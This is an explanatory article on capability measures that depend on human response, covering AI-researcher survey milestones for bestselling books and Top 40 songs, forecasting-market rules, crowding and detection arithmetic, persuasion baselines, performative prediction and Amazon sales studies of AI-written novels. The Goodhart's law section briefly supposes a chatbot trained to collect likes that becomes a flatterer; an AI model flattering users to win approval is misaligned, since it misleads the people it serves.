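# How AI-generated content changes capability measures that depend on human response

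## Capability milestones that depend on how people respond

Researchers score AI systems on many tasks by using a list of correct answers or a program that checks the output. For some tasks, they instead treat the public's response as evidence of what the system can do, such as whether a novel sells, a song enters the charts, a post draws comments or an argument changes some readers' minds. These responses can change even when the system doesn't, because people now come across a great deal of AI-generated text, music and video. This volume of content can affect both how people treat any single piece and what that piece has to compete with.

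### Two milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and several colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers. Two of the milestones concerned popular success. One required a system to produce a work of fiction, long or short, that was "good enough" for the New York Times bestseller list. The other required it to "compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" and deliver the complete song as an audio file. Grace's team kept both wordings when it repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

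Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones, so the 2016 samples were small, with 27 people for the book and 38 for the song. Respondents each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average passed 50%. This gave 33 years for the book (2049) and 11.4 years for the song (late 2027).

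The later rounds were larger, with 738 responses in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and 2,778 in the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 round put 33 of 39 tasks within ten years, including the song and the book. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* gives dates for the book of around 2038 in the 2022 round and around 2030 in the 2023 round. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander used a simpler figure for 2016 and 2022, the median of the respondents' own answers, which gives somewhat different years.

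| Survey round | Song good enough for the US Top 40 | Book good enough for the New York Times list |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2027 (simple median 2026) | 2049 (simple median 2046) |
| 2022 | simple median 2029 | about 2038 (simple median 2032) |
| 2023 | by 2033 | about 2030 |

These forecasts are old and uncertain. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that put the bestselling novel at 2034. It also gives 2059 as the 2016 survey's figure, so the 2016 answers have been reported as 2046, 2049 and 2059. The form of the question also affected the answers. According to AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* (2017), respondents asked when the chance of a Top 40 song would reach 50% typically said in ten years, while those asked for the chance after ten years typically said 27.5%. By December 2026, only one date in the table has arrived,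 the simple median of 2026 for the song. Songs made with AI have charted and AI-written novels have sold, but whether either meets a milestone depends on how one reads "good enough".

### Quality or chart position

The milestone of writing a Top 40 song can refer to a level of quality, which a system meets by writing songs as good as those that chart, even if nobody releases them. It can also mean that a song has to appear on the chart.

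The survey's instructions favour reading the milestones as tests of quality. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that respondents saw, under which a task counts as feasible if a lab with the best resources could get an AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would decide to. The poker milestone is worded similarly, as play "well enough to win" the World Series of Poker. As Alexander recounts, all three judges who graded the milestones agreed that the program Pluribus met this one in 2019, when it beat human players who included a World Series champion, and none insisted that a program enter and win the tournament.

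Researchers can test a poker program against champions without entering it in the tournament, but they have no comparable way to test whether a novel could become an American bestseller. Anyone who wants to know tends to wait and see whether it reaches the list. A researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, faced this problem when grading the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. The researcher counted only what AI systems had publicly done, and conceded that this was conservative because a milestone can be feasible before any system has achieved it. The researcher graded both the song and the book as not yet achieved.

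Even a much more modest milestone, writing a high-school history essay that would receive high grades, caused disagreement. Rethink Priorities marked it as unmet, citing a teacher who had scored two ChatGPT essays at 9 out of 20 or lower, and reasoning that a student who got a top mark with an AI-written essay would probably have talked about it. Alexander's list marks the same milestone as met in 2023. Both were judging much the same technology at about the same time, but they had no agreed set of teachers to grade the essays.

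Retellings mostly drop the reading in which the milestone is about a book's quality. The abstract of the 2017 paper shortens it to "writing a bestselling book (by 2049)", and the World Economic Forum's *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict* presents it as a coming event. In Alexander's table, a novel "becomes" a bestseller. It is hard to know which reading the respondents had in mind, but the 2016 answers about a neighbouring milestone, a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, offer a hint. Respondents who gave probabilities put the imitation at 60% within ten years and the Top 40 song at 27.5%, which could mean they thought chart success needed more than a convincing song. But those who gave years put both at ten years, and with roughly twenty people in each group, the difference may mean little.

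### How forecasting sites settle it

People who run forecasting questions have to declare an outcome, so they define the milestone by an event. Metaculus, a site that collects and scores predictions, has had the question *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times…?* open since July 2022. A book that is good enough for the list but never appears on it would not resolve the question. The estimate from 99 forecasters was 25 October 2029, and the question can run until the end of 2099.

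Choosing the event removes one ambiguity but leaves open what makes a book AI-generated. Related questions on Metaculus use different criteria. One is about whether a book "written by a language model" will reach the list before 2030, and forecasters gave this a 52% chance. Another is about number-one fiction bestsellers "primarily written by AI", and a third is about a newspaper article that the New York Times acknowledges was written entirely by AI. A novel that a person plotted and revised but a model drafted might meet one of these criteria and not another.

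*Will a book claimed to be written by an AI make the NYT…?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, depended on what people said about a book's authorship. It would resolve YES if the New York Times bestseller page listed a book with a serious claim to AI authorship by the end of 2025. When a trader asked about borderline cases, the question's creator explained that the name on the spine did not matter. A book published under Al Gore's name would count if he said that an AI had written it. So would a book that an AI wrote and a person trimmed, but not one that a person wrote and an AI edited. The creator admitted that there was a lot of room between these cases and that the decision would be subjective.

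The question resolved NO on 1 January 2026, but it tested what AI can write only indirectly, because a YES required a public claim that AI had written the book. If a publisher had released a novel written wholly by a model without saying so, and it had topped the list, the answer would still have been NO. One trader bet on YES because a serious claim seemed likely even for a book to which a person had contributed a good deal. The rule is sensible for a betting market, since outsiders can check a public claim but usually cannot check how a manuscript was written.

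### Reception measures

A *reception measure* is a measure of capability whose result is a human response, such as a sale, a click, a vote, a rating or a changed opinion. The bestseller and the Top 40 song are reception measures if treated as events. The opposite is a measure whose result the task itself determines, and the clearest example is mathematical proof. A proof-checking program tests each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. The same file will get the same verdict next year, however many other proofs people have written and whatever mathematicians think of AI. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the theorem they care about, but after that their tastes don't affect the result.

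Many measures fall between these extremes. Grace's surveys also had a milestone for theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", which depends slightly on how editors and referees respond. The word "today" helps by tying the standard to the journals of the survey year. The song and book milestones don't specify a year, so a respondent in 2016 could have been thinking of that summer's Top 40 or the Top 40 in whatever year the song came out.

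It matters which, because a reception score has at least four inputs apart from the system. One can write it as

score = f(system; rival works, audience, eligibility rules, known provenance)

and a comparison between two systems, or between two versions of one system, is clean only if everything after the semicolon stays the same.

Charts and bestseller lists rank works and have a set number of places, so whether a work makes the list depends partly on its rivals. A song enters the Top 40 by beating the song at number 41 that week, which may be strong or weak.

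The *reference audience* is the group of people whose responses produce the score, at a stated time and place. For the US Top 40, it is American listeners in a particular week. Ten years later, the group has some new members and different habits, and it may have heard thousands of AI-made songs, while the earlier group had heard none.

An *eligibility rule* decides which works a chart, list or prize will count. The page that Manifold used has 55 places, five in each of 11 categories, and one trader was surprised to find that four of the categories were for children or young adults. A book that counts as a bestseller on this page might not make a list with only one category. The people who compile a list could also exclude all AI-made works, in which case even the best system would score zero.

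*Provenance* means who or what made a work, and how much of it. It affects the score through what buyers and sellers know or believe about it, and this can happen before any reader has opened the book. In a BBC report that someone posted under the Manifold question, James Daunt, who runs the bookseller Waterstones, said that the chain would stock AI-created books if they were clearly labelled and customers wanted them, but that he did not expect that to happen. When Grace's team defined human-level AI elsewhere in its survey, it told respondents to disregard parts of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and gave jury service as the example. The book and song milestones carry no such instruction of their own. If some readers simply prefer novels by people, a machine could write as well as any bestselling author and still miss the bestseller list.

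### When a moving score is a problem

Some capabilities can't be checked with a proof or an answer key, so researchers have to use reception measures. An argument is persuasive if it persuades people, and a song is popular if people choose to play it. A researcher could score an essay for its logic or a melody for its structure, but would then have to show that these scores predict what audiences do, which again requires a reception measure. Developers face this problem when they test whether a model can shift opinions.

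A changing score is also not always a problem. A publisher deciding whether to bring out an AI-written thriller next spring wants to know how readers will treat it then, given the competition and attitudes to AI at that time. If sales of such books have halved because the shops are full of them, the lower figure is the right one to use. Similarly, an election official who wants to know how much a chatbot could sway voters this year needs a result that reflects this year's voters. Adjusting either result to match the audience of 2022 would make it less useful.

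A score that depends on how people respond can be misread as a measure of the system alone. Suppose a developer tests a model's persuasiveness, then tests its successor two years later on new volunteers and finds a smaller effect. The successor may be less persuasive, or it may equally be more persuasive but tested on people who had grown wary of chatbots. A safety rule that takes effect above a certain score would apply in the same way in both cases, and a chart of AI progress that plotted the two results on one line would look the same.

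## Why the same work can score differently in a fuller market

A developer who finds that a newer model persuades fewer people needs some idea of how much the score can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Four small calculations with invented numbers illustrate this. In each, the work or system stays the same while something around it changes, such as the number of rivals or what the audience has already heard.

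### A share of a larger total

In the simplest model of a market, a work's share of sales is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer:

share = v / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here v is the work's own appeal, and the sum runs over all n works, including this one. The rule comes from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, according to Decision Science News.

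Suppose a shop sells 100 equally appealing novels, so that each gets 1% of sales. Publishers then add 300 AI-written novels that are half as appealing. Total appeal rises from 100 to 250, and each old novel's share falls to 1/250, or 0.4%, even though the old novels haven't changed and readers like them as much as before. This is *crowding*, in which an unchanged work gets less attention or fewer sales because more works compete with it. Even if the new novels were only a tenth as appealing as the old ones, they would still cut each old novel's share to about 0.77%.

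A lower share doesn't have to mean lower sales. If the new books attracted enough new customers to multiply total sales by two and a half, each old novel would sell as many copies as before. Luce's rule also assumes that newcomers take sales from all works in proportion, so a novel that outsold another by two to one still will. Statisticians call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics program, whether this assumption is plausible depends on whether the unmeasured influences on each choice are independent. They often aren't, because someone who likes one romance tends to like others. If the shop had 50 romances and 50 westerns, each genre had its own readers who made up half the market, and all 300 newcomers were romances, each old romance's share would fall from 1% to 0.25% while each western's stayed at 1%.

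Newcomers can also put people off buying at all, which Luce's rule leaves out. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a customer's benefit from a work as

benefit = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

where q is the work's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the cost of searching through AI-generated material. It grows with the volume of that material, D, and with β, the customer's sensitivity to the clutter (η only sets the scale). Customers pay this cost even when they want a book by a person, so some of them leave the market without ever preferring an AI book. Zhang and Zhang also simulated a market with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. They chose settings under which some of the human creators would survive and others wouldn't, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism and can't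 show how strong crowding is in practice. Amazon's sales records, which the next section covers, are better evidence on that.

### More attempts

In the bookshop example, each AI-written novel gets 0.2% of sales and ranks below every old one. A few might still do much better than their average appeal would suggest, and a larger number of titles gives more chances for this to happen. If each title has a probability p of charting, and the titles succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of n titles charts is

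1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each title has a 1 in 100,000 chance of charting, the chance that at least one charts is about 1% with 1,000 titles and about 63% with 100,000, even though the titles are no better. A system whose titles are each ten times as likely to chart, but which has only 1,000 on sale, would have a chance of about 9.5%. A weak system that people use heavily can therefore reach a chart before a stronger one that they use little.

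Two measures of the same market can move in opposite directions, because crowding can lower a single AI song's chance of charting while the extra attempts raise the chance that at least one AI song charts. If crowding halved each title's chance of a hit to 1 in 200,000, then 100,000 titles would still have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

The assumption of independence may not hold, because songs from one model may resemble each other and all fail if listeners tire of the style. Even so, a report of a first success is much more informative when it includes the number of attempts. Grace's surveys defined a task as feasible if a well-resourced lab could do it within a year, which is enough time to release a great many songs.

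### Judges who have learned to suspect AI

*Audience adaptation* is a change in how people respond to a kind of material after seeing a lot of it. A reader who has seen hundreds of AI-written reviews might get better at spotting them, or might start to suspect everything. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities by measuring *sensitivity*, which is how well judges tell AI work from human work, separately from *response bias*, which is how ready they are to say "AI" regardless of what they see.

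Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both. Let H be the proportion of AI works that judges call "AI", and F the proportion of human works that they also call "AI". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

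The theory assumes that each work gives a judge an impression of how machine-like it is, and that the judge says "AI" when this impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that AI and human works give. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means judges lean towards saying "AI".

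Suppose judges at first call 70% of AI works and 30% of human works "AI". A later audience could be warier, or it could be sharper:

| Audience | Says "AI" to AI works | Says "AI" to human works | d' | c | AI works that pass as human | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| Warier | 84% | 48% | 1.04 | −0.47 | 16% | 68% |
| Sharper | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 | 16% | 84% |

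The last column assumes equal numbers of AI and human works and uses a formula from University of Birmingham teaching notes, 0.5 + (H − F)/2. The warier judges are no better than the first group at telling the works apart, and they get slightly fewer answers right. But AI work passes as human only about half as often with them, because they label more of everything as AI, including almost half of the human works. A developer who showed judges only AI texts would see the pass rate fall from 30% to 16% and couldn't tell whether the judges were better at detecting AI or only warier.

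Confusing a change in response bias with a change in ability can lead to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their response bias changes, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d' is free of response bias only if the impressions follow normal curves with the same spread for both kinds of work. They consider the equal spread especially doubtful, and researchers can't check it with yes-or-no answers alone. Researchers can ask for confidence ratings to check it, or show judges an AI work and a human work side by side and ask which is which. Judges need no cut-off for the side-by-side comparison, and under the theory's assumptions both the first audience and the warier one would pick correctly about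 77% of the time. d' can also change because the works change. Even with the same judges, it would fall if human authors began to write more like chatbots.

If people guess that AI made a work, its score falls only if they mark down work they think AI made. The experiments in the section on recognising and labelling AI work test whether people do this.

### A control group that has heard the arguments

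Persuasion experiments usually report a *persuasive effect*, the difference in average opinion or behaviour between a control group and people exposed to a persuader. The control group is one kind of *comparison baseline*, which is whatever a result is compared with, such as rival works, human performers, or people who saw nothing relevant.

Suppose 50% of a control group agree with a policy, compared with 60% of people who read a message supporting it. The message's effect is 10 percentage points. Two years later, the researchers repeat the experiment with the same message. Again, 60% of its readers agree, but agreement in the control group has risen to 55% because some of its members have already heard the arguments. The effect is now 5 points.

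If 60 in every 100 people accept an argument once they hear it, and 50 already agree, a message making that argument wins over the other ten. If five of those ten have been persuaded elsewhere by the second test, the message wins over only five, and its measured effect falls from 10 points to 5. The effect also falls as a share of the people still unconvinced, from 20% (10 of 50) to 11% (5 of 45). A higher baseline doesn't always shrink the effect, though. If the message had raised agreement in the second audience from 55% to 65%, the effect would still be 10 points. To interpret a change, researchers need to know what both audiences had heard before the experiment.

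Human performers can shift a comparison in the same way. If a chatbot's essays score 60 and professional writers improve from 50 to 55 by using AI, the chatbot's lead halves even though its essays are as good as before.

### Luck in the Music Lab experiment

These calculations leave out how people influence each other's choices. Charts and download counts show people what others have picked, which makes success depend more on luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured this effect by running the same market several times, which nobody can do with a real chart. The study's website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers. Visitors could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and download it.

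The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, the eight worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Each world had about 700 people, and each independent group had about 1,400.

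If success depended only on the songs and people's tastes, the eight worlds should have ended with similar charts. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, and compared this with its share in each world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. On average, a song's share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so chance differences between groups of visitors can't fully explain the differences between worlds. In both experiments, downloads were also spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group.

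Luck and inequality were both greater in the second experiment, which the researchers attributed to the stronger signal of popularity. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each. Sorting the songs also moved the popular ones to where people look first, and the audience changed from 36% female to 74%, probably because the researchers recruited through different parts of the site. They doubted that the change in audience mattered much, but it is a small example of a reference audience changing between two tests. Download counts were also low. The eight worlds of the first experiment had 6,626 downloads in total, or about 17 per song in each world, so a few early downloads could put a song well ahead. A national chart has far larger counts. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising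 and reviews add to it.

An AI-written song's chart position is only one of the results it could have had, because success depends partly on luck. A song that misses the Top 40 might have made it under the same conditions with better luck, and one that gets in may be no better than many that didn't. Luck also makes extra attempts more valuable, at least for songs of middling quality, because any of them could become a hit.

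### What would make two scores comparable

Psychologists have a name for the condition that scores from different years would have to meet. *Measurement invariance* means that people with the same true level of a trait get the same scores, apart from chance, whichever group they belong to and whenever they take the test. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, discuss it as a condition for meaningful comparisons of averages between groups or over time. For a test of an AI system, one can write it as

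P(score | ability, year) = P(score | ability)

In words, once you know the system's ability, the year of the test should tell you nothing more about its likely score.

A reception measure uses people's responses to measure a system, whereas an anxiety questionnaire uses questions to measure people. If listeners gave a song 7 out of 10 in 2023 and new listeners give the same song 6 in 2026, the measuring instrument, in this case the listeners, has changed.

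A simple version of the psychologists' model is score = *a* + *b* × ability, plus chance. *Metric invariance* means that *b* is the same on both occasions, so a given gain in ability always adds the same amount to the score. *Scalar invariance* means that *a* is the same too. An audience lowers *a* if it takes a point off anything it believes to be AI-made, and lowers *b* if it skims so quickly that good and mediocre essays get similar marks. To use invented numbers again, if *a* is 20 and *b* is 0.5, a system with an ability of 60 scores 50. If *a* then falls to 10, a better system with an ability of 70 scores 45.

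Researchers disagree about how strict the condition should be. *Assessing Statistical Anxiety Among Online and Traditional Students* treats averages as comparable only if the amount of random error also matches. *Testing for Measurement Invariance (MI)*, which followed Black women living with HIV, accepts comparisons over time if at least some of the questions show metric and scalar invariance. The looser standard is more useful for testing AI because it requires only that some items work the same way on both occasions. A test designer can look for such items by showing later audiences unchanged material, known as anchor items, which the section on developers' persuasion tests describes. But a chart provides only one position per song, and two positions from different years can't show whether listeners have changed.

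### Systems that change their own audience

An audience can change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as age or fashion. It can also change because of the system researchers are trying to measure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem with models whose predictions influence what they predict. In its main example, a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

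They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with settings θ. They then judge the model by its average error on those data, which they call its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model with the smallest error on last year's data may do worse on the data its own use produces.

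Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose that without feedback the coin comes up heads 70% of the time, 20 points above even, and that each point of predicted bias adds a tenth of a point to the real bias. If a model predicts 20 points, the true figure becomes 22. After retraining, the model predicts 22 and the true figure becomes 22.2, and the process settles at about 22.2. They call this a stable point because further retraining wouldn't change the model. They also proved that retraining reaches such a point if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

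Publishing AI-written books can have a similar effect on readers. If one model's novels fill the shops and readers become warier or buy less, the next model's novels are sold to those same readers. The original framework assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, but novels from 2024 are still on sale in 2026 and readers remember the ones they disliked. A later version by Brown and colleagues fits the book market better because the next state of the data depends on the current state as well as on the model in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as "stateful". In it, people may eventually stop adapting to one model, but a new release can start the process again.

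A system's own effect on readers depends on how much people use it. A small company whose model writes one novel in ten thousand has little influence, and mostly faces changes that other companies' models have caused. Perdomo and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for changes in data over time from any source. The company's scores become hard to compare across years whether its own model or others caused the change, but it couldn't do much about this by releasing fewer books.

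### How this differs from Goodhart's law

People often explain failing measures with Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to collect as many likes as possible and end up with a flatterer.

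Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone aims at a measure, while performative prediction also covers cases in which nobody does. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road, which then becomes slow because so many drivers take it. None of these drivers wants to distort the system's estimate. Similarly, a person who publishes one AI-written novel in the hope of a few sales adds to crowding without trying to affect anyone's score. Measurement invariance, by contrast, is a condition that scores either meet or fail, whatever the cause, so either optimising for likes or a change of fashion could break it.

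A developer can partly separate these explanations by retesting an old model without changing it. If its score has fallen, the developer's own efforts to raise the score can't be the reason, but other people's might be. For instance, marketers may have flooded a site with posts designed to attract clicks.

Goodhart's law also applies to how people choose evidence. *Embedded Agency* describes a form called regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. Judging AI music by the one song in 100,000 that charted selects for luck as well as quality, so the system's next song will probably do worse.

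### Whether a relative score is simply correct

Market share is the right measure for questions about today's market, as it was for the publisher with the AI-written thriller. A bestseller is a book that sells more than other books, so a novel's 0.4% share is accurate even if the novel would have sold better in an emptier shop. Comparisons between two systems are also fairly reliable if researchers test both at the same time on randomly chosen halves of the same audience. They show which system does better with that audience, though another audience might prefer the other one.

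Even for questions about the present, it matters whether the score describes the impact of one more AI-generated work or of all of them together. In the bookshop example, each AI-written novel has 0.2% of sales, but the 300 together have 60%. In the persuasion example, the second experiment correctly estimates that sending the message now would gain 5 points. If AI-written messages had also moved the control group from 50% to 55%, the total effect of AI on opinion would be 10 points, and an official who looked only at the experiment would see half of it.

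The objection doesn't make comparisons across years reliable. A fall from 1% to 0.4% can't show that a system has become worse at writing novels, and a first hit after 100,000 attempts can't show that it has become better. Such comparisons were never clean, since human novelists have always faced changing tastes and competition, and few people would measure the progress of human writing by comparing sales from different decades. AI adds another problem, because the systems whose progress people want to track can also change the market in which they are scored. As they become cheaper and more widely used, the market may change faster, so the error can grow along with the progress being measured. The direction of the error is also hard to predict, since crowding and suspicion lower the scores of individual works while extra attempts make a first success come sooner.

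Comparisons with an unchanged work are more robust. If the share of a human novel from the original 100 also falls from 1% to 0.4%, the fall is weak evidence about the AI novel. Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the two shares is still meaningful, unless readers begin to rate lower only the book they believe a machine wrote.

If a safety rule set its threshold at a persuasive effect of 8 points, the message in the example would exceed it in the first experiment and fall below it in the second. The message could still have a 10-point effect on people who hadn't yet heard the arguments, perhaps in another country or on a newer issue.

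## Sales records: AI-written novels on Amazon

Amazon's ebook store is a real counterpart to the imaginary bookshop. Anyone can publish a novel there at almost no cost, and since 2023 many people have used AI to write one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how these novels sold and how other novels fared alongside them.

### Novels with AI text and their sales

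A large publisher gave the team its daily records of Amazon ebook sales, which cover about 500,000 titles and roughly 95% or more of the copies sold. The team took self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluded titles with very few sales, and drew a random sample that roughly matched each genre's share of new releases. About 60% of the sample was romance of some kind. The final sample had 14,419 novels, and the team tracked their sales until the end of June 2026. None of the novels included a disclosure about whether AI had helped to write them.

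The team then ran the full text of every novel through Pangram, a commercial *AI detector* (software that estimates how much of a text, image or recording is AI-generated). Pangram splits a text into passages and labels each one. A novel's score is the percentage of its passages with any label other than "Human Written". Chakrabarty and colleagues say a novel has substantial AI text if its score is above 25%. The table covers each novel's pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale.

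| Passages flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The average novel with substantial AI text therefore sold about half as many copies as the average novel with none. The pattern holds at other cutoffs. Novels with scores above 10% made up 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales, while those above 50% made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

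A few novels with substantial AI text sold very well. The top earner brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and eight novels under a single author's name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's cut. If the detector is right about these books, novels with substantial AI text can attract many paying readers. The sales figures don't measure how much planning, selecting and rewriting people did.

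The share of sales going to novels with substantial AI text rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of books, not to models becoming much better at writing novels. Of 385 authors who published more such novels after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. The team also cites a New York Times report on an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or around 250 per novel. The top earner in the sample outsold all of Hart's novels combined.

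### How much of the growth is accumulation

In the team's data, the number of novels released grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The number that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by more than half.

Much of this growth would have happened without AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Its catalogue began with one quarter of releases and ended with 13 quarters of them, so it would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of novels every quarter. The rest of the growth came from an increase in releases, with the average quarter having about 2.9 times as many as the first.

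The buildup of older novels can also cause the fall in revenue per novel. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each sells ten copies in its first quarter and one copy in every later quarter. In the first quarter, 100 novels sell 1,000 copies, or ten each. In the thirteenth, 1,300 novels sell 2,200 copies, or 1.7 each. Sales per novel have fallen by 83%, even though nothing about the novels or their readers has changed.

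The team's other comparison avoids this problem by covering the same sales period for every novel, from its pre-orders to day 90. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling novel fell in six of the eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight. The second result is much better evidence of crowding because it excludes weak AI novels, which could lower the average for all novels.

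Even so, a simple account of crowding doesn't fit the timing well. AI novels were arriving throughout, yet revenue per novel rose in 2024 for every group, including novels with substantial AI text, and fell only afterwards. The revenue figures are also approximate, because they are units multiplied by price and the records don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service.

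### Whether human novels lost more than numbers would predict

Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the novels in their random sample by Amazon sales rank within each genre and kept the top 25. Among novels new to these lists, the share with substantial AI text rose from near zero to 31%. Unlike Amazon's own lists, these leave out nearly all traditionally published books, everything from before 2023, and every self-published novel outside the sample. If the sample had included one in ten eligible novels, its top 25 would extend to about 250th place among all eligible novels.

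The early lists were also easy to enter. Science fiction makes up 3.1% of the sample, or about 450 novels. If the genre grew at the same rate as the whole catalogue, only about a dozen of these had come out by the end of March 2023, and all of them would have made the "Top 25". Some of the later turnover happened because the lists filled up. The share of novels with no AI text that kept their places from one quarter to the next fell to about 28%, then recovered to about 62%.

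Novels with no AI text held 88% of the top places where AI novels made up the smallest share of a genre's catalogue, and 63% where they made up the largest. The larger share of AI novels could produce a drop of this size by itself. If a human-written novel always has twice the chance of an AI-written one of getting a top place, human novels will hold 89% of the places when AI novels are 20% of the catalogue, and 67% when AI novels are 50%. This drop occurs even though the AI novels haven't improved and readers haven't changed their minds about them. To detect either change, a researcher would have to track the relative chance per title, which stays at two to one in this example.

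The comparisons between genres are observational, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. In fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common, revenue per novel rose by 35% for books with no AI text. They therefore doubt that a decline across the whole market explains the losses elsewhere. But this is one group of genres out of eight, and a fashion for fantasy could also have raised revenue there. AI novels may also have spread fastest in genres that were easy to imitate and already crowded.

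Holloway's *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books* mentions Jess Michaels, a self-published author who reported a steep drop in sales as ChatGPT improved. This fits the crowding account but doesn't settle it, because one author's sales can fall for many other reasons.

### A wider sample with a different result

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), covers all kinds of ebooks, including nonfiction. They counted new English-language titles in Amazon's 30 categories and found that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They also drew a random sample of 331,360 books from 2020 to 2025 and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram. The share of previews with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023,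 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales records, so they used the number of ratings each book had received on Amazon, which they found tracks sales closely. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, Reimers and Waldfogel used the growth in ratings between February and April 2026 to estimate how many each book would have six years after release. Figures for books from late 2025 depend heavily on this estimate. Compared with other books in the same category and month, those with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings.

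Reimers and Waldfogel agree with Chakrabarty and colleagues that AI books are numerous, sell poorly on average and include some successes, but they disagree about what happened to human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books and the attention they received stayed about the same, and that authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards.

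Part of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Authors can publish more while earning less from each book, so rising output doesn't rule out crowding. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which gives most weight to typical books, while revenue per novel depends mainly on the biggest sellers. Self-published romance may also be more exposed to competition from AI than cookbooks or medical textbooks.

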